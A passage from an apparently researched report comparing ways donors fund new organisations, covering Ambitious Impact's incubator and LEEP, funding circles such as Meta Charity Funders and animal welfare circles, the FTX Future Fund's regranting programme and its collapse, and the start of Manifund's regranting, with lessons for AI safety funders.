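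LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports programmes in 40 countries, seven of which have adopted limits on lead in paint with LEEP's support. The organisation grew from 18 to 43 staff in 2025 and took in $13.3 million. In Pakistan, the market share of brands selling lead paint for homes fell from about 88% in 2021 to 41% in 2024. In Malawi, the share of brands using lead-based ingredients fell from 89% to 4%. But two major manufacturers in Malawi have a contamination problem, and brands with 48% of the market still exceed the recommended limit, up from 35% in 2024. These brands exceed it by far less than they did in 2021. LEEP estimates that the changes in the two countries will protect about 8.5 million children.

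Ambitious Impact's appeal to donors gives a larger number, saying that LEEP "now protects 46.6 million children" at $1.66 each, but later calls the 46.6 million a projection. The projection comes from LEEP's model of the effects of 13 programmes up to the year 2100, which LEEP describes as mostly predictive. The $1.66 is an expected value from an outside estimate, Founders Pledge's 2023 *Lead Exposure Elimination Project*. LEEP's model puts the cost of preventing the equivalent of one lost year of healthy life at $4.49, with a range from $0.78 to $12.93 based partly on staff intuition. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to Lead Paint in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, a study for GiveWell, describes its estimates as highly uncertain because there is little data on basic questions, such as how often people repaint their homes.

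LEEP looks like a hit even if donors count only the paint already off the market, but it is harder to say how much of that success is due to the first donors. LEEP spent $4.9 million in 2025, with support from Bloomberg Philanthropies and Coefficient Giving among others, and all of that money contributed to the result. LEEP's executive director, Clare Donaldson, described a similar difficulty in *How LEEP Is Eliminating Lead Paint, One Country at a Time* (Gertler, 2026). She said it was hard to know how much credit to take when a spray paint manufacturer in the United Arab Emirates removed lead from a product it exports widely.

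One success like LEEP also doesn't mean that others will follow at a steady rate. Savoie guessed in 2023 that perhaps one in 25 of his charities had a significant chance of reaching the size of a "unicorn", the investors' word for a start-up worth over $1 billion. With four or five charities in a cohort, that rate would produce one candidate every five or six cohorts. The incubator now aims for at least one unicorn in every cohort, but it defines the term more loosely, as a charity that combines exceptional scale and cost-effectiveness. Its trustees concede that they don't yet fully understand what causes such successes.

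### The valley of death

A seed grant pays for roughly the first year, and the years after it are harder to fund, a gap Ambitious Impact calls the "valley of death". Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* gives typical budgets of $150,000 for the first year, $250,000 for the second and $400,000 for the third. Years two to five together cost about $2 million, or 13 times the seed grant. Governments rarely consider funding such young projects, and GiveWell doesn't give top charity status to a charity that can absorb only $1 million a year.

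Savoie thinks the gap exists because the same donors pay for both stages. Thirty people can easily cover a few first-year budgets, but not the much larger ones that follow. D-Prize, which gives new organisations $20,000 each, has found that its grantees also struggle most at this point. The gap also limits what an incubator can responsibly start. Ambitious Impact had promising ideas for mental health charities and people keen to found them. It expected the Seed Network to fund these charities, but had no confidence that anyone would pay for their second year. This is partly why it helped start a separate circle for mental health donors.

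In March 2025, Ambitious Impact secured a partnership worth $500,000 a year for three years to fund charities between 12 and 36 months old. If nine charities start each year with typical budgets, those in their second and third years need a total of $5.85 million a year, or about $4.4 million if a quarter have closed. The partnership covers roughly a tenth of that. Ambitious Impact also looks for donors who can give $100,000 to $500,000 a year, to make bridge grants of $50,000 to $300,000 while a charity builds the track record that larger funders want. Smaller donors have fewer options. In a discussion of *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, one reader knew of no expert-run fund through which they could support global health charities at this stage.

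The trustees are considering a grantmaking arm, independent of the incubation team, that would monitor all the charities and decide which deserve more money. The people who coach the founders would take no part in the decision. Catalyze has the same conflict of interest, and it could copy this arrangement more easily than it could copy Ambitious Impact's research.

### How far the record carries over to AI safety

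Catalyze has shown that the Seed Network's procedure is easy to copy, but its success rates probably aren't, because they depend on work done before donors are involved. A Seed Network member who knows nothing about newborn care receives a report on an idea chosen over hundreds of others, whereas Catalyze's members mostly see plans that the founders brought with them.

Savoie would reply that founders matter more than ideas. He says that, of everything the incubator tracks, the co-founders best predict how a charity turns out, and that the top 20% of founders produce most of the impact. This is encouraging for an AI safety incubator, which can assess people even when it can't assess research plans. But he observed this among charities whose ideas had nearly all passed the same screening. When every idea is fairly good, the remaining differences will come mostly from the founders. The idea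 could matter much more in a field where some research plans may be useless or harmful.

The other difference is that Ambitious Impact estimates how many people or animals a charity helps and by how much, using years of healthy life for people and days of suffering for animals, and divides by the cost. Its headline figure of 75 million people reached is much weaker evidence. A reader in Uganda said he could reach a million people with any message for $10,000. Donors can check a charity's impact estimates. First Embrace, one of the four charities from December 2025, teaches Nigerian hospitals to keep underweight newborns in skin-to-skin contact with their mothers. It plans to treat 600 babies in its first year and projects 156 lives saved. It thinks the risk of death for such babies may be as high as 30%, and Ambitious Impact estimates that this kind of care reduces deaths by about a third.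 Those figures imply about 60 lives saved among the 600 babies, rather than 156. The founders may have a good explanation, such as benefits to babies outside the 600, but a member who did this calculation would know to ask.

AI safety donors have no comparable measure, because nobody can convert a number of papers or users into a reduction in the risk of catastrophe. LEEP is the closest parallel, because it also works through governments and companies for benefits that are mostly decades away. However, LEEP can retest paint from the same shops, and doctors already know that lead harms children. A team testing safeguards for AI agents can show that a safeguard works in its tests, but the danger it is meant to prevent may come from systems that don't exist yet.

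Without such a measure, donors also learn less from closures. Ambitious Impact wants a charity to shut down when it misses its benchmarks, so a closure can show that the system works. An AI safety nonprofit is more likely to close because it runs out of money or its founder takes another job, and a weak one can continue for as long as funders like it.

Savoie is doubtful about copies of his programme. He advises new incubators to specialise, to support their organisations for three years rather than three months, and to ask first whether anyone will fund the years after the seed grant. AI safety may find that later funding more easily than global health, since its large funders have more money than they can easily spend. Savoie puts the chance of success at one in three for charities from his own programme and one in ten for those from elsewhere, and the lower figure is a safer starting guess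 for a Catalyze member. Even that estimate depends on someone being able to tell which organisations lead the field.

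## Circles that take open applications

Most donor groups have no incubator to supply their proposals. In the United States they usually call themselves giving circles, and members pool their money and choose charities together, mostly local ones. *In Abundance* (Loson-Ceballos and Layton, 2024) counted nearly 4,000 such groups, in which about 370,000 people gave more than $3.1 billion between 2017 and 2023. The Johnson Center's *Rooted in Community* (2026) still uses these figures, but the total is rough because the researchers had incomplete information on most groups. Where they knew nothing about a group's giving, they assumed that every member gave $1,000 a year and that 39% gave another $3,000 directly to the same charities. More than half of that assumed money never passed through a circle. About half of members give less than $500 a year, and 53% of groups decide by majority vote.

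Donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good, have built circles that invite any organisation in their field to apply. Members typically give $100,000 or more a year, and each decides separately what to fund. Open applications avoid a weakness of Catalyze's circle, whose members see mostly Catalyze's own graduates. But somebody has to read all the applications, and most applicants spend time writing one without getting a grant.

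### The default design

Ambitious Impact set up five circles within about a year, in fields from mental health to animal welfare, and then published *Funding Circles*, a guide for donors who want to start their own. The guide recommends 5 to 10 core funders, though other passages put the ideal at 5 to 12 or 7 to 14. It also recommends an outer circle of roughly 2 to 10 more funders, who receive emails about promising applicants but don't join the discussions. The outer circle usually adds 10 to 20% of the money. The exact size of the core matters less than having enough members for different views while keeping the group small enough for most of them to talk on one call.

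The circle holds two rounds a year. Organisers publish a call, accept applications for a month, and shortlist the 15 to 30 most promising. Members have five to seven days to read these before the first of three video calls, where they discuss the applications and pick a "point person" to investigate each strong candidate. Two or three weeks later, they meet again to share their findings. After another two or three weeks, each member announces what they will fund. The chairs then encourage members to fund grants together and look for donation swaps, in which two members pay each other's grants to reduce transfer costs. These steps take nine to eleven weeks, plus the time for screening, which is longer than the two months Ambitious Impact allows for a round.

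In Ambitious Impact's mental health circle, the member who expects to give the most to a candidate usually leads the checks on it for the whole group. That member has the strongest reason to be careful but is probably also the candidate's biggest supporter, so the others should allow for possible bias when they read the notes.

Members decide separately and discuss who will pay for what, without the automatic cost splitting that some AI safety funders use. The third call can help them avoid the problem in the hypothetical Catalyze round, where gifts went to teams that could not start. A member who hears that a team is $30,000 short can still change their mind, but only if they have kept some money back.

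Volunteers can run a small circle. Ambitious Impact suggests starting with two organisers and about five funders. It thinks a paid coordinator may not be worth the trouble if the work takes under ten hours a week, but would hire one for a circle of, say, eight members who have full-time jobs and each give millions of dollars.

Some networks coordinate much less. Big Bang Philanthropy, a group of global health funders, calls any organisation supported by five or more of the group's members a "Big Bang charity", and expects new members to give substantially to at least five of these. This steers new money towards organisations that already have several funders, which helps growing charities but not teams seeking their first grant.

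### Experts as members, and what goes wrong

Some members of Ambitious Impact's circles have given part of their money to an expert, who then joins the circle and grants it as a member. Ambitious Impact says this works well because these experts are well informed and improve the discussion. Catalyze's regrantors also choose grants for donors, but Catalyze has not said whether they discuss the proposals with the members who choose for themselves. An expert who joins the calls also helps members who make their own decisions. For example, the expert might point out that a similar project failed three years ago, and the others can ask how similar it was.

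The risk is that everyone follows the expert. In a circle of ten members with $50,000 each to grant, one person could end up directing all $500,000. Members can guard against this by writing down their own ratings before the expert speaks. Ambitious Impact doesn't name the experts, or report how much they granted or how those grants turned out, so the case for this arrangement rests on the organisers' impressions.

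The guide also describes how a few members who don't fit can spoil a circle for the rest, because of their personalities or because they give far more or far less than the others. Ambitious Impact advises organisers to remove such people tactfully, even if they are large donors. It also recommends starting with a narrow scope, since broadening it later is easier than narrowing it.

A circle should also avoid relying on one member for more than half of its money. The guide doesn't explain why, but the circle would lose most of its grants if that member left or had a bad year, and applicants would have good reason to tailor their applications to that member. Catalyze's circle may be close to this limit. If the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is a member, its $150,000 grant to Luthien makes up 48% of all the circle money that Catalyze has reported.

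Ambitious Impact is undecided about several other practices. Monthly meetings between rounds build a sense of community, but busy members often miss them. Companies are hard to compare with charities and need different checks, so Catalyze sends them to a separate investor network. Catalyze does admit institutions, but they tend to coordinate differently from private donors, and it is unclear whether including them helps.

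Ambitious Impact was recruiting members and a director for its circles when it published this advice, and it measured none of these effects. The published results of individual circles are better evidence.

### Meta Charity Funders

*Launching the Meta Charity Funding Circle (MCF)* (Gage, Skoglund and Savoie) announced a circle in mid-2023 for "meta" charities, which help other people or organisations do good, for example by raising money for them or drawing people into a field. *Meta Charity Funders* (Savoie, 2024) described it as about ten funders who offer an alternative to Open Philanthropy and EA Funds. The members are anonymous. Organisers expect each to give at least $100,000 a year, nearly seven times Catalyze's minimum, but nobody has to give if the proposals aren't good enough. New members can spend their first year observing.

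| Round | Applications | Grants | Share funded | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (autumn 2023) | 101 | 6 | 6% | $686,580 | $114,000 |
| 2 (spring 2024) | 109 | 11 | 10% | $2,043,176 | $186,000 |
| 3 (autumn 2024) | 69 | 10 | 14% | $362,893 | $36,000 |
| 4 (spring 2025) | about 60 | 10 | 17% | about $550,000 | $55,000 |

In Meta Charity Funders' first round, nine active members met every two weeks for two months. The organisers cut the 101 applications to 38, and the circle interviewed 20 of those applicants. The circle later reported that by October many members had nearly reached their donation limit for the year or had less time than they had expected. The largest of the six grants was an offer to match up to $200,000 in donations to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

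Meta Charity Funders first predicted that it would give 20 to 50% more in its second round than in its first. It then widened the forecast to between $500,000 and $3 million, which would have been too broad to help applicants much. It gave almost three times as much as in the first round, and nearly half of the money went to one project.

The third round's total was 82% lower. Meta Charity Funders said this was because members set calendar-year budgets and have usually spent much of the money by autumn. That can't be the whole explanation. The first round was also in autumn and gave nearly twice as much as the third, while the fourth was in spring and gave only about $550,000. The second round stands out mainly because it included a few very large grants.

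After the third round, one reader compared the total with the $100,000 minimum and asked whether the circle had only two or three members. Across 2024, members gave $2.4 million, which would average about $240,000 each if there were ten of them, well above the minimum. But one or two members could have given most of that. Meta Charity Funders hasn't published how much each member gives, so outsiders can't tell whether the circle follows the guide's advice about dominant donors.

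A circle can give a project a small grant first and a larger one once there are results to judge. Mieux Donner, which raises money in France for cost-effective charities, received $13,600 in the third round to pay for marketing and an intern. By March 2025 it had raised about €112,000 from 156 donors, and the circle gave it another $149,333 in the fourth round.

Benjamin Anderson, who organises people to respond to government consultations, was already partway through a British project when he received $1,000 in the third round. He received $51,600 in the fourth round to do the same work across Europe.

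Meta Charity Funders listed eight fourth-round grants worth about $530,000, fewer than the ten it had counted in an earlier call for applications. It coordinated the round with Open Philanthropy, although the circle had started partly as an alternative to that funder. *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) reports $1,565,333 in grants from Open Philanthropy's own call, which two of the circle's donors supported. Adding the two totals would probably count some money twice.

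Meta Charity Funders opened its fifth round in October 2025 and promised decisions by mid-December (*Request for Proposals*, 2025). The circle also invited donors who occasionally give $10,000 or more to join an outer network and receive its recommendations. It does not appear to have published results for that round or a call for applications in 2026.

### Its AI safety grants

Meta Charity Funders made two grants openly to AI safety, both in its second round. It gave $30,000 for a report on the business case for investing in companies that make AI safer, and $1 million of a requested $1.3 million to an anonymous project that builds up the AI safety field. The two grants make up about 28% of the money from the first four rounds, and the $1 million grant accounts for almost all of that share.

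Two other grants may have benefited AI safety. An anonymous project that helps people move into work on global catastrophic risks received $170,000 in the first round. The other grant went to Anderson, whose consultations may cover AI safety among other topics.

Readers asked why the $1 million project was anonymous and why the circle was well placed to fund it. The organisers replied that they couldn't share much, that some applicants prefer anonymity, and that a bad reason for wanting it would be a red flag. There may well have been a good reason, but the anonymity prevents other donors from learning from the circle's largest grant or checking how it turned out.

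Most new AI safety teams would also fall outside the circle's scope. Luthien and Wiser Human probably would not qualify because they work on safety directly, but Catalyze probably would because it helps other people start organisations.

### Why it rejects applications

After the first round, Meta Charity Funders gave four common reasons for rejection. One was that many projects were out of scope, which the organisers said was mainly their own fault because they had launched before they knew what their donors wanted. Another was an unclear or implausible theory of change (an account of how the work leads to the intended result).

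A third group asked for too much too early. Members hesitate to give about $150,000 or more to a new project, and are particularly wary of one that wants to more than double its budget after less than a year of demonstrated success. But in the third round the circle gave $150,000 to Bedrock, a new firm set up to advise wealthy donors, before it had started work with its first official client. Members decide separately, so the organisers can describe what members usually like but can't bind them to it.

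The last reason was that a project seemed unlikely to find enough money elsewhere to survive. This seems to conflict with the circle's aim of funding work that other major funders are unlikely to support. A project can meet both requirements if other funders would refuse it now but accept it in two years. In its 2025 call, the circle asks applicants to show how they will attract other funders once they have a track record.

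### Two circles for animal welfare

In *Announcing the Strategic Animal Funding Circle!* (2024), James Özden sought donors who give upwards of $100,000 to $250,000 a year to help farmed animals. About 150 groups applied to the circle's first round and 11 received money, according to Özden's *Strategic Animal Funding Circle* (2025). The first two rounds together gave about $900,000 to 16 organisations.

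Strategic Animal Funding Circle listed these grants roughly in order of how many members liked or funded them. The two largest, at $150,000 each, came twelfth and thirteenth of the fifteen. One went to an animal law centre at the University of Toronto and the other to a group that campaigns for better corporate standards. Both might well have lost a vote. This is good evidence that when members decide separately, a few enthusiasts can fund something most of the circle would not have chosen. Karnofsky worried that large groups would prevent such grants.

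Members nonetheless care about the size of a request. Most give around $100,000 a round, so a $150,000 request has to look better than five $30,000 requests, and it often doesn't. They also turn down projects they expect a larger funder to cover. Sometimes they know before the applicant does that another funder has agreed to pay.

In its spring 2026 call, Strategic Animal Funding Circle said its typical grant was $50,000 and its total was about $500,000 a round. Another round is due around September. The circle uses cage-free hen campaigns as a rough benchmark for cost-effectiveness, and AI safety donors have no equivalent benchmark.

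The India Animal Welfare Funding Circle received applications from 314 organisations in its first round, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 102 passed a first review, 54 received full scores and 17 got grants, worth about $585,000 in all. Six donors took part. *India Animal Welfare Funding Circle* is unusually frank about how well the round worked.

Most scores (68%) fell between 5 and 7 out of 10, so they did little to separate the middling candidates. Interviews revealed problems that weren't apparent from the written applications. Evaluators rated work on cage-free eggs highest, but donors funded only one of the four organisations doing it, because they weren't sure that more money would speed up progress. Shrilaxmi (2025) had warned in *Launching the India Animal Welfare Funding Circle* that donors' priorities might differ from priorities based on research alone.

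One donor said they had learned more about the field in a few months than they would have in a year alone. The organisers still don't know whether the circle changed where donors gave or only helped them carry out decisions they had mostly made already. They plan to ask donors in the second round whether they would have funded each organisation without the circle. Every circle could ask this question, and the answers would be a better guide to its effect than the total granted, which includes money donors would have given to the same organisations anyway.

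### What applying costs

An open round uses a lot of applicants' time. If each application to the India circle took ten hours, the 314 organisations spent 3,140 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The 297 that received nothing spent 95% of those hours. The true figure could be much lower or higher. The Meta Charity Funding Circle's organisers say on their application form (2025) that they usually ask only for information most organisations already have. That helps an established charity more than a new team, which may have to write its first budget to apply.

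Low acceptance rates are normal in philanthropy. The Lawrence Foundation, which supports a wide range of charities, funded 18 of 2,722 requests (0.7%) in its December 2025 cycle, while the circles fund between 5% and 17%. The third round of Meta Charity Funders granted about $5,300 per application received, and the India circle about $1,900. Even the lower figure would repay ten hours of work on average, but not for a team outside a circle's scope, whose chance of a grant is close to zero.

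The main benefit of a shared application form is access to donors whom founders could not otherwise have reached, because the circle's members are anonymous. Organisers often say that the form saves applicants from writing to many donors separately. If ten members each had their own ten-hour form, a single application would save 90 hours, but few founders would otherwise have spent those hours.

Many applications reach only a few screeners instead of the whole circle. In the first round of Meta Charity Funders, organisers removed 63 of the 101 applications before the busier members looked at them, and the India circle dropped 212 of 314 at its first review. A screener who misjudges an unusual idea can keep it from all the circle's donors, whereas an applicant who approached ten donors separately would have ten chances.

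Some circles share applications with other funders. Farmed Animal Funders, a larger network, passes applications about fish and other aquatic animals to the Strategic Animal Funding Circle if applicants agree. *Expression of Interest*, a sign-up form for outside donors, describes the Strategic circle's plan to forward them a handful of roughly 100 applications that its organisers found promising but couldn't fully fund.

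Rejected applicants usually learn little. After the first round of Meta Charity Funders, one rejected applicant praised the short form, the quick reply and the "great specific feedback". By autumn 2025, the organisers had stopped offering feedback and contacted only applicants who interested them. One applicant to that round asked publicly whether anyone had heard back. Detailed feedback is hard to give when each of ten members may have a different reason, but a short note on whether the members discussed the application would take almost no effort. It would help a founder decide whether to improve the proposal or look elsewhere. The India circle sent comments to the organisations it turned down, even though it had the most applicants.

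Members' budgets determine how much a round gives, so applications with no real chance take up time without adding money to the field. Clearer calls may help. Meta Charity Funders published its reasons for rejection after the first round, and over the next three the share of applications it funded rose from 6% to 17% and the organisers noticed better applications. But 26% of applications to the India circle came from groups that rescue or care for animals directly, even though its call ruled out shelters and most long-term care. The circle now plans to combine a narrower call with direct approaches to promising organisations. That should waste less time, but it will also favour teams the organisers already know, which is the bias an open call is supposed to reduce.

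Animal Charity Evaluators' *Announcing our latest Movement Grant Recipients* describes a way to take open applications that takes less work. In early 2026 the organisation received 447 expressions of interest and invited 91 groups to submit a full application. It funded 25 of the 91, and the 356 groups it did not invite were spared writing a full application.

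## The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme

In an open circle, one or two screeners can stop an unusual idea from reaching any donor. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund tried to avoid this problem by giving more than a hundred people their own grant budgets. The fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of its money came from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It supported work to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. By mid-June, less than four months after its launch, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

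### How the programme worked

The fund started the programme in February with about 20 invited regrantors and expanded it to over 100 in April. It set aside over $100 million for a trial of about six months. The announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), offered regrantors budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars. After the expansion, the smallest budgets were $100,000, and more regrantors were near the bottom of the range than the top. At least fifty "grant recommenders" had no budget, but the fund gave their suggestions some weight.

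The fund recruited its first regrantors from its own networks, then let anyone apply or recommend someone else. It wanted people with relevant expertise and good judgement who would find projects its staff were likely to miss, and it tended to favour people without easy access to money. It assigned people to versions of the programme partly at random. The fund did not publish the regrantors' names, and readers disagreed about whether it should. One wanted a list so that founders could contact the right person, while others feared that regrantors would face constant flattery and that founders would tailor proposals to whoever seemed easiest to persuade.

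Regrantors found projects, checked them and dealt with the founders. Fund staff then screened each recommendation, mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. Staff were less likely to approve grants to organisations that effective altruist donors already supported.

The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether it later supported the projects they had seeded. These incentives were somewhat at odds with the programme's purpose. Pay for volume, together with budgets that expired after six months, encouraged regrantors to make more grants. The fund had recruited regrantors to find projects its staff would miss, but the reward for follow-on funding encouraged them to choose projects the staff would like.

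According to the Future Fund's June 2022 update, regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. More than half of the regrantors had made none, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. Grants and investments of less than $50,000 made up 110 of the 168 and totaled $2 million. The 11 worth at least $500,000 totaled $23 million, including $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. AI was the largest area, with 60 grants worth $11 million.

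### What the fund learned from three ways of giving

The fund also ran an open call and let its staff make grants directly:

| Method | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | $380,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

Future Fund staff were most excited about regranting. They thought most of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and were about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. Regranting also took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. That comparison leaves out the hours regrantors spent, so regranting may not have taken less time overall.

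The open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 4%. Staff had hoped to attract technology founders from outside effective altruism, but most of the applications they liked came from people already in the movement or working on the same problems. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a plan. The fund had also asked for projects that could grow very large. It wanted them to start small, but received requests for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff spent much of their time debating borderline cases.

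Staff-led grants went roughly as the team expected. It thought the grants would be good, but it also thought other funders would have paid for most of the best ones anyway.

The fund estimated that about 80% of the money in regrants went to grants it would probably have made even without deferring much to the regrantor. This suggests that regrantors wasted little money, at least by the staff's standards. It also means that only about $6 million went to grants that depended on the fund's deferring to the regrantor. Regrantors seem to have contributed more by finding projects than by judging them differently from the staff.

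The fund made all of these assessments itself, before most projects had produced results. It planned a more systematic review in October. One reader suggested waiting a few years and then comparing projects that had narrowly won funding with those that had narrowly missed it, which would have provided much better evidence. The fund collapsed in November. Manifund, which credits the fund with pioneering regranting, later ran its own programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants also rely on individuals who can act quickly.

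### When the most optimistic judge decides

Giving many people the power to fund a project makes it more likely that somebody will fund a bad one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on a separate, imperfect estimate of its value, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate. The highest of many estimates is usually too high, even if all of them want what is best for everyone.

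Suppose a project's true value is −1, on a scale where zero means no net good or harm. Each judge's estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A judge funds any project they estimate to be above zero, so they fund this one only if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that all *N* judges reject it is 0.84ᴺ, so the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84ᴺ. This is about 50% with four judges and about 89% with thirteen.

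The example assumes that all thirteen judges see the project, that their errors are independent, that none adjusts for the presence of the others, and that one judge has enough money to fund the project alone. If the judges all read the same sources and make the same mistakes, the probability falls towards 16%. It is also 16% if only one of them hears of the project.

The curse may therefore be a bigger problem for circles than for regrantors. Regrantors with separate networks often look at different projects, unless founders go from one to the next until somebody agrees. Members of a circle all read the same proposals. But a circle member who gives $15,000 can do little alone, while some Future Fund regrantors controlled millions.

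### What the remedies cost

The table shows the results of several other rules that thirteen judges could follow, for both the bad project and a good one worth +1, with the same errors. The central screener is as fallible as the judges and approves only projects it estimates to be worth more than zero.

| Rule | Chance of funding the bad project | Chance of funding the good project |
|---|---|---|
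| Any judge can fund it | 89% | nearly 100% |
| Any judge can fund it, but only if it looks better than 1 | 26% | nearly 100% |
| Any judge can propose it, and a central screener must agree | 14% | 84% |
| A majority must vote for it | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Any judge can veto it | nearly 0% | 11% |

Giving every judge a veto reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic judge decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A single screener turns down far fewer good projects, but still rejects 16% of them.

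Judges can also protect against the curse without talking to each other, by setting a higher bar when they know that others could fund the same project. In a version of the model where projects' true values vary around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two judges should fund a project only if they estimate its value above 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it above 1. A higher bar only slightly reduces a good project's chance of funding when many judges see it, but reduces it a lot when only one does. A lone judge who raises the bar from zero to 1 funds the good project 50% of the time instead of 84%. Regrantors are most useful for projects that nobody else has noticed, so they should raise their bar only when they have reason to think others have seen the proposal.

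The table, in which majority voting does best, doesn't account for time or shared prejudice. Consultation takes time even without a vote, and some opportunities don't last. One regrantor read a paper by Braden Leach, a law student, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity policy. The Future Fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, so Leach could accept it before he had to answer a law firm's job offer. A circle that takes nine to eleven weeks would probably have been too late to fund him.

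Shared prejudice matters most for unusual projects. Suppose a project is worth +1, but most experts underestimate it by 2, perhaps because it uses an unfamiliar method. They rate it −1 on average, the same as the bad project, so a majority would fund it only 0.2% of the time. If any judge can act alone, it gets funded 89% of the time. The judges cannot tell the two projects apart by their ratings.

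Bostrom and colleagues consider a historical version of this objection, which is that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, if he had deferred to others with the same access. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have made people too cautious in the past, in which case the curse would have helped to offset that caution. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the opposing side and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

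How much review a grant needs depends on what could go wrong. A circle can let its enthusiasts go ahead if the worst result is a wasted $20,000, but others should have a chance to object first if the project could spread dangerous information or advance AI capabilities. The Future Fund roughly followed this principle. Its staff screened recommendations mainly for harm and let regrantors judge merit. Staff reported that few recommendations seemed harmful, but acknowledged that they might have blocked some worthwhile projects when they were unsure about the risks.

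### What the collapse did to grantees

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, after billions of dollars of its customers' money went missing. The Future Fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Bankman-Fried was convicted of fraud a year later.

Some grantees had made plans around money that never arrived. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, reports that Korbinian Kettnaker began a PhD at Cambridge that October with a promised grant of $158,000. His college gave him until the end of January to find other funding, but he found none and left the day after the deadline.

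The lawyers recovering assets for FTX's creditors could ask grantees to return money they had already received. US bankruptcy law allows these lawyers to reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy, and other claims can reach back two years, which covers the Future Fund's entire existence. Even a grantee who had spent the money on the agreed project could receive a demand. A lawyer told Howcroft that about a dozen recipients of $100,000 to $2 million had contacted him by April 2023, though none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand.

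By 2024, FTX's lawyers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*, which quotes a court-appointed examiner. The lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and started with the largest. They decided the smallest were not worth the cost of pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters.

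Organisations that had passed FTX money on to others sometimes protected the final recipients. GiveWell received $1.5 million through another charity and sent it to the charities it recommends. It later paid back $625,000 from its own unrestricted funds, which ensured that nobody would pursue those charities. Effective Ventures, the legal home of several effective altruist organisations, repaid $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, as it reported in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The Future Fund's regrantors could not protect recipients this way, because they only recommended grants and never held the money.

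The deadline for new claims in the US bankruptcy court passed in November 2024, after two years in which many grantees could not be sure whether they would have to return money they had already spent. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* advises that most grantees who had not been sued by then should be safe, unless they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand pointed out that courts elsewhere might allow more time, though he doubted that anyone would hire lawyers there to recover a small grant.

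### Many deciders, one donor

The Future Fund had over a hundred regrantors, who could correct for each other's blind spots when judging projects. But the fund depended mainly on one donor, so the regrantors all lost their budgets at the same time.

If each donor has a 5% chance of being unable to pay in a given year, a programme with one donor has a 5% chance of losing all its funding that year. A circle of twelve donors who give equal amounts and whose risks are independent also loses 5% on average, but it has almost no chance of losing everything. It has a 46% chance of losing at least one donor, which usually removes about 8% of its money. The remaining members can often cover that gap by giving a little more.

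AI safety donors are not fully independent of one another, since many of them made their money in technology. Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its resources also shrank in 2022, partly because shares in Meta fell. It paused most new commitments in AI safety and related fields for about a month while it decided how much to raise its standards. By January 2023, it estimated that only 40 to 70% of the money it had granted in those fields over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. It gave the loss of other funding as one reason for the change, along with growth in the number of good projects. A team that had never applied to the Future Fund could therefore miss out on a grant from Open Philanthropy because the Future Fund had collapsed.

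Open Philanthropy also invited applications from affected grantees, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It eventually spent $753,162 helping individuals change career plans, in addition to supporting organisations. This funding helped some grantees but made the field more dependent on its largest remaining funder.

The fund screened its grantees, but grantees also needed to know about the donor. In the discussion of the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues, former employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm described mismanagement there in 2018, though they disagreed about some details. The head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum and had taken FTX money, said he had long considered Bankman-Fried dishonest and had warned colleagues. Others who had asked around heard only that the early staff had left on bad terms. People shared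 concerns about the donor privately, if at all, and several had asked for confidentiality because they feared retaliation.

Better checks might not have uncovered the fraud, which also fooled professional investors. Founders can still limit the damage from a donor's failure by waiting for the money to arrive before resigning or signing a lease. A circle can help by paying grants promptly instead of promising them in instalments, and by telling founders how much of the total comes from its largest member.

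## Manifund's regranting programme

In July 2023, eight months after the Future Fund collapsed, Manifund announced a smaller and much more public regranting programme. Its 14 regrantors would give away about $2 million over six months, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund did not pay its regrantors, and it published their names, grants and reasons. Donors paid in before regrantors made offers, so founders had less reason to fear that promised money would never arrive. But $1.5 million came from one anonymous donor, so the programme depended on a single person almost as much as the Future Fund had.

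### From proposal to payment

A grant begins when someone posts a public proposal on Manifund's website, or when a regrantor hears about promising work and asks the person doing it to apply. A regrantor then commits part of their budget and explains why in a public comment. Other regrantors and ordinary donors can add money.

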